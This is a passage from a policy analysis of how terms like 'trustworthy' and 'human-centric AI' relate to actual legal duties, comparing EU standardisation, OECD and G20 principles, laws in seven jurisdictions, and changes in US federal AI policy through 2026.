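A headcount is a poor measure of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources described national committees with dozens of members, of whom about twenty follow the work and at most five write the text. One expert recalled hearing very similar points from people from seven countries and later realising that they all had the same line manager. The Commission, however, pointed out that the small business association leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness.

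Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was neither transparent nor balanced. In April 2026 the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) raised further questions about public access to agendas, minutes and membership. The Commission had argued that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

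The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the case on 25 November. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies have too much influence within the committee.

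### A dispute over "risk"

The most consequential argument over a definition in JTC 21 seems to have been about "risk". ISO standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a company's commercial goals, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, large American companies wanted JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management system that the Act requires of providers. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing the corresponding European project. One expert who worked on both committees warned that the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". For example, a company selling software that reads medical scans could have weighed missed tumours against the revenue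 from launching early.

The proposal failed, and JTC 21's experts agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required it. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall purpose differed from the Act's. The argument delayed work on the European standard by more than a year.

If the proposal had succeeded, it could have weakened a provider's duty without any change to the AI Act. The episode supports the critics' claim that definitions matter, but it also shows that the Commission can reject a definition that doesn't fit the law. The dispute doesn't appear to have involved the word "trustworthy".

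### Acceptable risk and the limits of expertise

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the EU treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. The Act prohibits some uses and allows high-risk ones if the provider meets certain requirements and reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The EU then presents systems that meet these conditions as deserving people's trust.

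Laux and his co-authors object that acceptable risk and trustworthiness are different things. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how one weighs possible harms against benefits. They reviewed research on trust and AI in the public sector and found that trust also depends on people's relationship with the institution using the system. People who distrust a benefits office may distrust its software even after experts have approved it, and others may trust software that they shouldn't. The three authors therefore doubt that the Act can produce the public trust it promises.

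One could reasonably reply that a safety law does not need to make people feel trust, and that authorities can check risk more easily than trustworthiness. But someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable. Article 9 of the Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. In practice the provider judges first, and for many high-risk uses no outside certifier has to agree, although one would normally assess a scan reader.

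In a second paper, on standardisation under the Act, the same three authors describe a dilemma. A standards committee could decide what fairness requires, but it has no democratic mandate to do so. It could instead write down only what everyone already agrees on, which would leave the hard decisions to developers and users. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, repeats this dilemma and adds that consensus may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias.

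Laux and his colleagues propose that standards should require providers to test their systems and to document and publish the results, so that people with a legitimate claim to decide can do so locally. A hospital might then learn how often a scan-reading system misses tumours in women under 40, and decide whether to buy it. This would give the hospital better information, but also more responsibility for the choice.

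There is also a good case for leaving much of the detail to committees, because legislators rarely know how to test a neural network and a statute is harder to update than a standard. The Center for Data Innovation argues, in a passage that NIST included in its 2019 plan, that if a law requires transparency but no standard defines it or explains how to measure it, nobody can objectively determine whether a system complies. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation opposes giving private organisations decisions about fundamental rights, but even she told Corporate Europe Observatory that leaving technical details to standards has some advantage.

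Her distinction between technical details and rights is sensible but hard to apply. A committee is well placed to specify how a vendor should measure missed tumours among different groups of patients, but its engineers have no special authority to decide how large a difference between those groups is tolerable. Yet Shrishak warns that if a standard includes only the measurement, a vendor may follow it fully and still sell a biased product. Hallensleben, the committee's chair, also thinks that standards focused on process can make outcomes harder to enforce.

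### The European standards at the end of 2026

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. The European Commission reports that they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. By February 2026 the Commission had not cited any standard for the Act in the Official Journal. It was considering guidance to fill the gap but had no plans at that stage to write its own "common specifications", which the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate.

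In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. They allowed a standard to be published without a separate formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the public comment stage, and they assigned small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. This saves time but gives organisations with few staff less opportunity to object to late changes.

The quality management standard, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, was still the only one available in October 2026. A vendor preparing for the high-risk duties can already use it to organise responsibilities among its staff. Authorities will presume that the vendor complies with the corresponding part of the Act only if the Commission cites the standard. The European standards for accuracy and human oversight are not finished, so the Commission cannot yet cite them.

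## The same words in different countries' laws

Standards committees in Europe can define "trustworthy" without naming a responsible party because the AI Act already names one. Governments elsewhere use much the same words but have very different laws, or none. Comparing these places provides a rough test of whether the words determine who is responsible for an AI system. If they did, places that use the same words should assign duties in similar ways.

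### From the OECD to the G20

The words spread between governments mainly through the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). This short document uses all four terms in some form. It sets out principles for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", its preamble refers to a "human-centric approach", and its first principle lists "augmenting human capabilities" among the benefits to pursue.

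An expert group of more than 50 people prepared the text at four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the OECD's list of participants, a South Korean vice-minister chaired the group. Four members, including employees of IBM and Microsoft, came from the OECD's business advisory body. DeepMind, OpenAI and the Canadian start-up Element AI each had an invited expert. Trade unions, privacy campaigners and officials from the European Commission, Russia and Singapore also took part. Nobody from China was a member. The list shows that companies had access, but it doesn't record what they asked for.

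The OECD probably borrowed less from the EU's final guidelines than the order of publication suggests. Its digital policy committee approved its own draft in mid-March 2019, more than three weeks before the EU's expert group published the version requiring AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. But OECD experts could have read the EU's December draft, and several of them also sat on the EU group.

The OECD did not define "trustworthy AI", so readers have to infer its meaning from five principles, the last of which is accountability. In 2019 that principle was a single sentence, under which "AI actors" should answer for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles, depending on their roles and the context. An AI actor is anyone who plays an active part in a system's life cycle, including individuals who operate it. In the hospital example, the term covers the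 laboratory, the vendor, the hospital and arguably the radiologist. A government could assign nearly all the responsibility to any one of them and still say it followed the principle.

AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that the OECD's 36 members and six other countries had adopted the principles. China and Singapore were not among them. China joined in June, when ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies, met in Tsukuba, Japan, with Singapore as a guest. Their statement, G20 (2019), has an annex that repeats the OECD's principles almost word for word and describes them as non-binding. The ministers supported the five principles but only took note of the accompanying advice to governments. They also left out the OECD's definitions, so they agreed that "AI actors should be accountable" without defining the term "AI actors".

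As host, Japan gave "human-centered" the most prominent place. The G20 ministers used the term in the headings on AI and on the future of society, and connected it with Society 5.0, the Japanese government's plan for economic growth and social progress through digital technology. In *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presented the outcome as the G20's first agreement on AI principles based on a human-centred idea.

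Companies lobbied the G20 too. DIGITALEUROPE's *2019 G20 Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy Recommendations* (2019) asked countries to support "global, consensus-based, industry-led standards". According to DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement* (2019), it and three other trade associations met senior officials in Tokyo the day before the ministers met. The ministers endorsed "industry-led" standards in a passage on digital security, but for AI they kept the OECD's wording, "multi-stakeholder" standards. If the associations influenced the text, they probably did so outside the AI principles.

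Each restatement gave governments more discretion. In a later declaration, reproduced in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, the G20 ministers supported both halves of the OECD text but promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". When EU and American officials affirmed their commitment to trustworthy AI in Pittsburgh in 2021, they cited the OECD's principles rather than the EU's own guidelines. The definition no longer required trustworthy AI to be lawful, although the OECD separately asks AI actors to respect the rule of law.

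In 2024 the OECD revised its text, which remains non-binding. It made one of the four terms less prominent by removing "human-centred values" from the heading of the second principle, though the phrase still appears in the paragraph below. It also expanded the principle on accountability from one sentence to three paragraphs, partly by moving material from the principle on safety. Under the accountability principle, AI actors should now keep systems traceable, manage risks at every stage and, where appropriate, co-operate with their suppliers and users.

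### Seven places compared

The table gives the main official terms and rules in each place. "Liability" means who pays a person whom the system has harmed.

| Place | Official term | Instrument | Binding? | Main duty-holder | Penalty | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Human-centric and trustworthy AI | AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Yes, in stages | Provider, with some duties for the deployer | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Separate product liability and negligence law |
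| Colorado | Automated decision-making technology | Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) | Yes, from January 2027 | Deployer, with documentation duties for the developer | Up to $20,000 per violation | Existing discrimination law, with fault divided between developer and deployer |
| Canada | Responsible development and management | Voluntary code (2023); AI and Data Act (proposed 2022, lapsed 2025) | No | Developers and managers that sign the code | None; the bill allowed up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | Existing law |
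| Japan | Human-centric AI | Social Principles (2019); AI Promotion Act (2025) | The Act is law, but companies face no penalties | Companies that develop, supply or use AI | None | Existing law |
| South Korea | Trust; human-centred AI in earlier ethics standards | AI Basic Act (in force 2026) | Yes | "AI business operators" | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Existing law |
| China | Responsible AI (2019); controllable and trustworthy AI (2021) | Principles and norms; generative AI measures (2023) | Only the measures | Provider of the service | Set mostly by older internet and data laws; suspension of the service | Existing civil law |
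| Singapore | Human-centric AI; trusted AI | Model governance frameworks (2019, 2020 and 2024) | No | Organisation using AI; under the 2024 framework, everyone in the supply chain | None | Negligence and contract law |

The EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all used some version of "human-centric", but their penalties range from 7% of turnover to nothing. Colorado's statute imposes binding duties without using any of the four terms.

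Seven places are too few for a statistical test, and they are not a random sample. But they are enough to refute the claim that using the same word leads legislators to impose the same duties. The choice of word may still have made some slightly more or less willing to regulate.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are useful to compare because they have much else in common. Both adopted the OECD and G20 principles, have civil-law systems, and often pass framework laws that set a policy and leave the details to ministries. Both issued human-centred ethics principles before legislating, Japan in March 2019 and South Korea in December 2020.

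The Japanese government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* says that people should decide for themselves how to use AI, and that developers, providers and users should share responsibility for the results according to the kind of problem. It leaves each group's share undefined, much as the OECD did two months later.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, but the Act did not fill the gap. It created a headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. Companies must co-operate with government measures, and should try to make their business more efficient by actively using AI. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and then offer guidance and advice. The Act contains no fines, so a company that ignores the advice mainly risks its reputation and its relations with officials. Those risks may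 matter more in Japan than a foreign reader would expect.

South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024, and it has applied since 22 January 2026. Its official title, as translated in MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026), presents it as a framework law for developing AI and creating "a Foundation for Trust". Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) explains that the Act covers three areas: high-impact AI, safety for the most powerful systems, and transparency for generative AI.

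South Korea's law requires companies offering high-impact AI to manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. Healthcare is one of the high-impact fields, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). Developers have further safety duties if their systems were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold the EU uses for models with systemic risk. South Korean officials called these further duties a world first, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

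In Japan, the enforceable duties of the scan reader's vendor come from medical device law, and the AI Promotion Act adds little. In South Korea, the vendor would also have to meet the duties for high-impact AI, and the science ministry could order it to correct a failure or suspend the service.

The hospital's position in South Korea is less clear. The Korean Act places duties on "AI business operators". *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that these are any entities in business related to the AI industry, and adds that the law has little detail on which company in the supply chain has which duty. The ministry's guidelines fill some gaps but are not binding. Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, complained that the "users" whom the law protects are organisations such as hospitals and banks, not the patients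 and borrowers affected. If that reading is correct, a Korean hospital using the scan reader would have fewer duties than a European one, which the EU AI Act treats as a deployer.

The most important text for the radiologist in Japan is a December 2018 health ministry notice, which predates both countries' AI laws. In it, the ministry said that AI only supports diagnosis, and that the doctor makes the final judgement and is responsible for it. The ministry was interpreting the Medical Practitioners' Act of 1948, under which only doctors may practise medicine. Critics of "augmented intelligence" fear exactly this allocation of responsibility, but Japanese officials derived it from a rule about medical licences.

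South Korea's penalties are also weak, as the maximum fine is trivial for a large technology company. The news site AlgeriaTech lists what can trigger a fine, such as a missing notice, the lack of a domestic representative where the law requires one, or disobeying a corrective order. Poor risk management is not on the list, so a company would normally have to ignore an order about it before facing a fine. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will generally defer fines and investigations for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death. The ministry's stated priority is industrial growth rather than punishment, according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026).

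In practice, the two countries are closer than the "binding" column suggests. They still differ on who must act and who can order action, but hardly at all on compensation. Neither AI law has a rule on it, and both countries' product liability statutes cover physical goods, so software sold by itself may fall outside them. The patient with the missed tumour might therefore have a better chance suing over a defective scanner than over defective software.

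### China's soft principles and binding provider duties

In June 2019, about a week after the G20 meeting, an expert committee under China's science ministry published eight principles with the subtitle "Developing Responsible AI". One of them, shared responsibility, calls for a system that makes clear what developers, users and other parties must each answer for. The same committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) added that AI should be controllable and trustworthy, and that humans are ultimately responsible. Neither text is binding, and neither specifies which humans are ultimately responsible.

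The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* are much more definite. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. A company that offers generative AI to the public in China must:

- use training data from lawful sources;
- stop and remove illegal content, correct the model, for example by retraining it, and report the case;
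- act against users who break the law with the service;
- undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm, if the service could influence public opinion.

The central provision makes the provider responsible as a "producer of online information content". Chinese internet rules already distinguished people who produce content from platforms that carry it, and gave producers their own duties. Regulators classed AI companies as producers, which made them responsible for text generated from a user's prompt even though no employee had seen it.

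In Chinese law, the choice of the word "producer" probably changed who had a duty, or at least settled who had it. Officials chose a category that has legal consequences, as European legislators did with "provider", whereas "responsible AI" has no such consequences in Chinese law.

In April 2023 the regulator proposed that generated content must be true and accurate, and that companies must retrain a model within three months to stop it repeating illegal output. After public comments, the July version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, sets no deadline for retraining, and exempts companies that do not offer their systems to the public. Both versions placed the main burden on the provider. The regulators weakened the duties without changing what they called responsible or trustworthy AI, which also suggests that the soft vocabulary did not cause the weakening.

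Chinese courts have had to decide who is liable for what AI systems produce. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, after its image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The company said it relied on another firm's model, but the court still treated the company as the provider. In a case reported in January 2026, a user sued after a chatbot gave him false information about a university and offered him compensation if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the chatbot was a service and not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault, and rejected the claim.

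China's 2023 measures would probably not cover the scan reader, because the vendor sells it to hospitals rather than to the public. The country's strictest duties on AI providers would be little help to a radiologist, since they mainly concern what the public can read and see. That priority comes from the government's control of information.

### Canada's bill and Singapore's frameworks

Canada also adopted the language of responsibility, but its binding rules never took effect. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, used "responsible" as a legal category to assign obligations. A person was responsible for an AI system if they designed it, developed it, made it available or managed its operation. For a "high-impact" system, that person would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased output.

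The category was so broad that the vendor and the hospital could both have been responsible for the scan reader, with no clear division of duties between them. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that would give separate duties to developers, to those who make a system available and to those who manage it. He also wanted rules for general-purpose systems.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told a House of Commons committee in February 2024 that they accepted the idea of regulation but thought the bill too broad or too vague. Meta objected to treating the ranking and moderation of online content as high-impact. Microsoft's witness came from its Office of Responsible AI, which suggests that such offices do more than review products. Civil society groups were also unhappy, mainly because the government had consulted few people before drafting the bill and had left important definitions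 to later regulations.

The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the governor general, on his advice, ended the parliamentary session. Company objections may have helped slow the bill, but they did not end the session.

Canada was left with a voluntary code from September 2023 on the "responsible development and management" of advanced generative AI, which the government had intended as a stopgap until the law took effect. The code is clearer than the original bill about who should do what. For example, developers should test a system for weaknesses before release, and managers should watch for harmful uses afterwards. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and the telephone company Telus were among the first to sign. Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused, saying that Canada needed builders more than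 referees.

Singapore has relied on guidance from the start. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019 and revised in 2020, is meant for organisations that use AI at scale, and one of its two guiding principles is that AI should be human-centric. An organisation estimates how likely and how severe a possible harm is, then decides how closely a person should supervise the system. A person might approve every decision, monitor the system and step in when necessary, or let it run unsupervised. Product recommendations on a shopping site could run unsupervised, while a missed tumour is severe enough to justify requiring a doctor's approval. The framework gives organisations a usable procedure for making AI "human-centric", but they judge their own risks.

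In 2024 Singapore published a second framework, for generative AI, which pays more attention to developers than the first. It proposes dividing responsibility according to how much control each party has, as cloud computing companies and their customers already do by contract. It also suggests that developers could promise to cover some of their customers' losses. A customer such as a hospital could ask for these terms in a contract, but the framework does not entitle it to them.

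### Colorado's changing terms and duties

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, regulated "high-risk artificial intelligence systems". A 2025 bill would have changed the term to "algorithmic decision system", but legislators did not pass that version. The current law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology". It also changed the duties, so Colorado is a useful case for separating changes in terminology from changes in legal duties.

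Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators tried to rewrite it at a special session in August 2025, but the talks failed over liability and they postponed the law instead. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reported that the proposed amendment would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. Robert Rodriguez, the senator leading the effort, told colleagues that businesses, unions, educators and consumer advocates had reached agreement but "big tech" disliked the liability, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Technology leaders warned that AI development would leave the state, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*.

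BSA, the software association that had also opposed duties for general-purpose AI in Europe, said the deal "fell short". In the same statement, quoted in Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*, it asked for clearer rules that would "build public trust in technology". BSA talked about trust while rejecting a rule that would make its members pay, which is close to what critics of the vocabulary predict. But it made the statement after the deal had failed, and the warning about jobs and investment seems to be the one that worked.

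In 2026 Colorado's governor convened a working group of technology companies and consumer advocates, and the new bill followed many of its recommendations (Axios, *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It removes the duty of care for both developers and deployers (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

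The remaining requirements mostly concern information. Suppose an employer uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants and rejects a woman who scored low. The vendor must have told the employer the software's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limits and how a person should review its results. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting the woman, it must explain the software's role in the decision. She can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a trained person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

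Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

The applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, and a court would divide fault between the vendor and the employer. If she won $100,000 and the vendor were 70% at fault but bankrupt, she might collect only the employer's $30,000. Under joint liability, she could have collected the full $100,000 from the employer. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor had intended, marketed or agreed to.

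The statute also protects employers. A contract cannot make either company cover liability for the other's discrimination, unless the employer used the software in a way the vendor never intended and the vendor had met its documentation duties. Outside that exception, a large vendor cannot use its standard terms to make a small customer pay for the vendor's discrimination. The Canadian code and the Asian laws in the table have no comparable rule.

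Most of the Act does not apply to hospitals' medical decisions or to medical devices under FDA oversight, so it would do little about the scan reader.

The important dispute over wording in Colorado is now about "materially influence", because the Act covers only technology that materially influences a decision. Under draft rules from October 2026, officials would presume such influence if the reviewer saw a result about the applicant and the final decision was consistent with it. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence of an independent review. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. He wants the test to depend on whether the reviewer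 understands the subject, examines the relevant information and can reject the result.

Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the research that Green collected indicates that people often defer to software without noticing, and the employer is far better placed than the applicant to show how it made the decision. If the state accepts the Chamber's test, an employer could escape many of its duties by showing that a qualified person made the final choice. The test would turn the argument behind "augmented intelligence" into a legal threshold without using the term.

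The Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed in late November. Enforcement may start later. LawFuel reported in June that a court had suspended enforcement until after a ruling on a request to block the law from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### Legal tradition, industrial policy and copying

Legal tradition explains some of these differences. China extended its rules on internet content, and Japan's health ministry relied on medical licensing. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares Colorado's new rights with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an American law that lets people see and correct the data used to refuse them credit. Tradition explains the approach to liability especially well, which nearly every place left to existing law, but is less helpful in explaining why Japan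 and South Korea, with such similar legal systems, made different choices about duties.

Industrial policy may help explain how strict the rules are, including why some penalties are small. South Korea wants to be one of the top three countries in AI, and its low fines and grace period fit that aim. Japan's government wants the country to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. Even the OECD hoped to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". But every government in the table wants a successful AI industry, including China's, which still put its main duties on the companies it hopes will succeed. This motive therefore cannot explain who has a duty.

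Copying from the EU best explains some of the laws' structure. Canada's "high-impact systems" appeared a year after the European Commission proposed rules for "high-risk" ones, and South Korea later used the Canadian term. Colorado's 2024 law combined "high-risk" systems with separate duties for developers and deployers. But South Korea did not copy the EU's list of prohibited uses or its large fines, and Colorado abandoned "high-risk" before the law took effect. Japan's legislators knew the European model equally well and chose not to follow it.

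Governments borrowed categories such as "high-risk" and "deployer" along with the duties attached to them. Legislative records could show how much of that borrowing was deliberate. The most useful comparison would probably be between successive South Korean bills and the European drafts available at the time. If a clause appeared in a South Korean bill soon after it was added to a European draft, it would be hard to attribute to legal tradition or a shared preference for the word "trust".

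## American federal policy when the official words changed

Since 2016 the American government has changed its preferred words for AI several times, most recently to "Super Intelligence". Comparing federal rules before and after each change avoids some problems of comparing countries, because the legal system and most of the companies stay the same. But presidents and technology change too, so a legal duty introduced at the same time as a new word may have another cause.

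### "Trustworthy" before and after December 2018

American officials seem to have adopted the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019, soon after the EU's expert group published its draft guidelines. The phrase is missing from the White House's main AI papers of 2016 and from an AI bill introduced in Congress in 2017. It appears in the 2019 update of the government's AI research plan and in that year's interim report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress.

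The timing is consistent with American officials borrowing "trustworthy" from the EU, but they may have chosen it independently, since many similar terms were in circulation. They also had domestic sources, because the 2016 research plan had already called for AI systems to be reliable, dependable and trustworthy, and Microsoft used the word in its response to the White House that year. If officials did borrow the word from the EU, they did not adopt its definition, as the American texts did not require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust.

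The table shows the main changes in federal wording and duties since then.

| Date | Official wording | Change in duties | Enforcement | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Trustworthy AI | Agencies had to follow nine principles and list their uses of AI | No penalty | Agencies were using more AI |
| July 2023 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | None; companies made promises | No dedicated enforcer | ChatGPT had come out |
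| October 2023 | The same | Developers of the largest models had to report to the government | Commerce Department, under a law with criminal penalties | The same |
| January 2025 | AI dominance | The reporting duty ended | None left for that duty | A new president |
| June 2025 | "Safety" dropped from the AI Safety Institute's name | None | None before or after | New priorities for the institute |
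| July 2025 | Truth-seeking and ideologically neutral AI | Vendors of language models had to accept new federal contract terms | Agencies could end a contract and charge the vendor | A campaign against diversity policies |
| September 2026 | Super Intelligence | Agencies had to change their wording; six companies made promises | No stated penalty | More capable models and several security incidents |

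### Duties under "trustworthy"

In December 2020 President Trump signed an executive order on trustworthy AI in the federal government. Such orders direct federal agencies and can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president power over them. This one covered the agencies' own use of AI, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. One of its nine principles required agencies to assign clear human responsibilities for designing, buying and using AI. The order had "trustworthy" in its title but did not define the word.

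Agencies also had to publish lists of their AI uses. If the hospital with the scan reader belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the department would have had to list the tool, but the vendor would have had no new duty. Agencies faced no penalty for a poor list. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information. By then Congress had written the requirement into statute, so a later president could not abolish it just by revoking the order.

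President Biden's administration expanded the phrase to "safe, secure, and trustworthy". In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments under that heading, and others joined later. Their promises included having outsiders test their models, protecting the models from theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, but no agency was responsible for checking.

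Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies and makes wilful refusal a crime. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report on the training, the security measures and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly but never finalized it.

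This was a real duty on developers, and it appeared under the heading "trustworthy". But its reach depended on the computing threshold and the 1950 law, and would have been the same under any other heading. The government had also been using the word since 2019 without regulating any developer. The sudden success of ChatGPT explains the timing much better.

### What survived 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, ending its reporting duty. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register (2025), to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the Biden policies as "overreaching and harmful".

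In this case the words and the duty disappeared at the same time, but the election explains both changes. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, a reason that did not depend on any objection to the word "trustworthy".

Agencies kept most of their duties when the wording changed. In March 2024, Biden's budget office required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, assess its impact and provide human oversight. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced the rights and safety categories with a single one, "high-impact" AI, and kept all three requirements. It dropped some others, including a duty to let people opt out of certain systems where practicable. Both policies cover medical diagnosis, so the veterans' hospital would have to test the scan reader under either one unless it obtained a waiver.

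The AI Safety Institute got a new name in 2025 with no change in its powers. Biden's Commerce Department created the institute within NIST to test advanced models and write guidance. In March 2025, *WIRED* reported that new instructions for the institute's research partners had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

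Those standards had been voluntary, and neither the old institute nor the new centre could block a model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed testing agreements in 2024, continued to work with the centre. The renaming came with a shift in priorities away from fairness and towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This shift could affect patients if nobody else tests whether a model works worse for people like them, although they had no right to such a test before.

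A month after the renaming, Trump signed an order against "woke AI". Agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". They must write these principles into their contracts, and a vendor that fails to comply after a reasonable time to fix the problem must pay the cost of removing its model. The administration that had dropped "trustworthy" thus gave vendors a new obligation based on other terms. An official may have to decide whether a model is neutral before ending a contract, but the order explains the terms only briefly and leaves much to the contracts and to guidance from the budget office.

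### Access to new models in June 2026

The next important change in federal policy came while the official term was still "artificial intelligence". On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access before a developer released a model to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that certain operators of critical infrastructure would also get access.

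The industry seems to have won much of what it wanted here by arguing about a number. The order was voluntary for companies. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has since described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. If that is right, developers came under much tighter federal control in the summer of 2026 without any change in what officials called the technology.

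### From "artificial" to "super"

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would officially rename AI because its name made the technology seem "fake". *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026) reports that a State Department official emailed staff the same day, instructing them to change every reference to AI in their documents and positions. The White House issued the legal instrument, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a week later.

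Under this order, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They also may not "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the rule applies. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless somebody amends them separately. NIST can therefore keep the title of its AI Risk Management Framework, although it has said it is updating its communications.

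The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That includes scan readers and spam filters. Biden's 2023 order and Trump's January 2025 order used the same definition, so the law has covered the same systems whether the official word was "trustworthy", "dominance" or "super".

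In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey calls the immediate change linguistic and expects the practical difficulty to be managing two vocabularies. A company may soon find "SI" in a federal document and "AI" in its contracts, its own policies and state law. The order's definition prevents confusion within the federal government but doesn't govern how a court reads a private contract.

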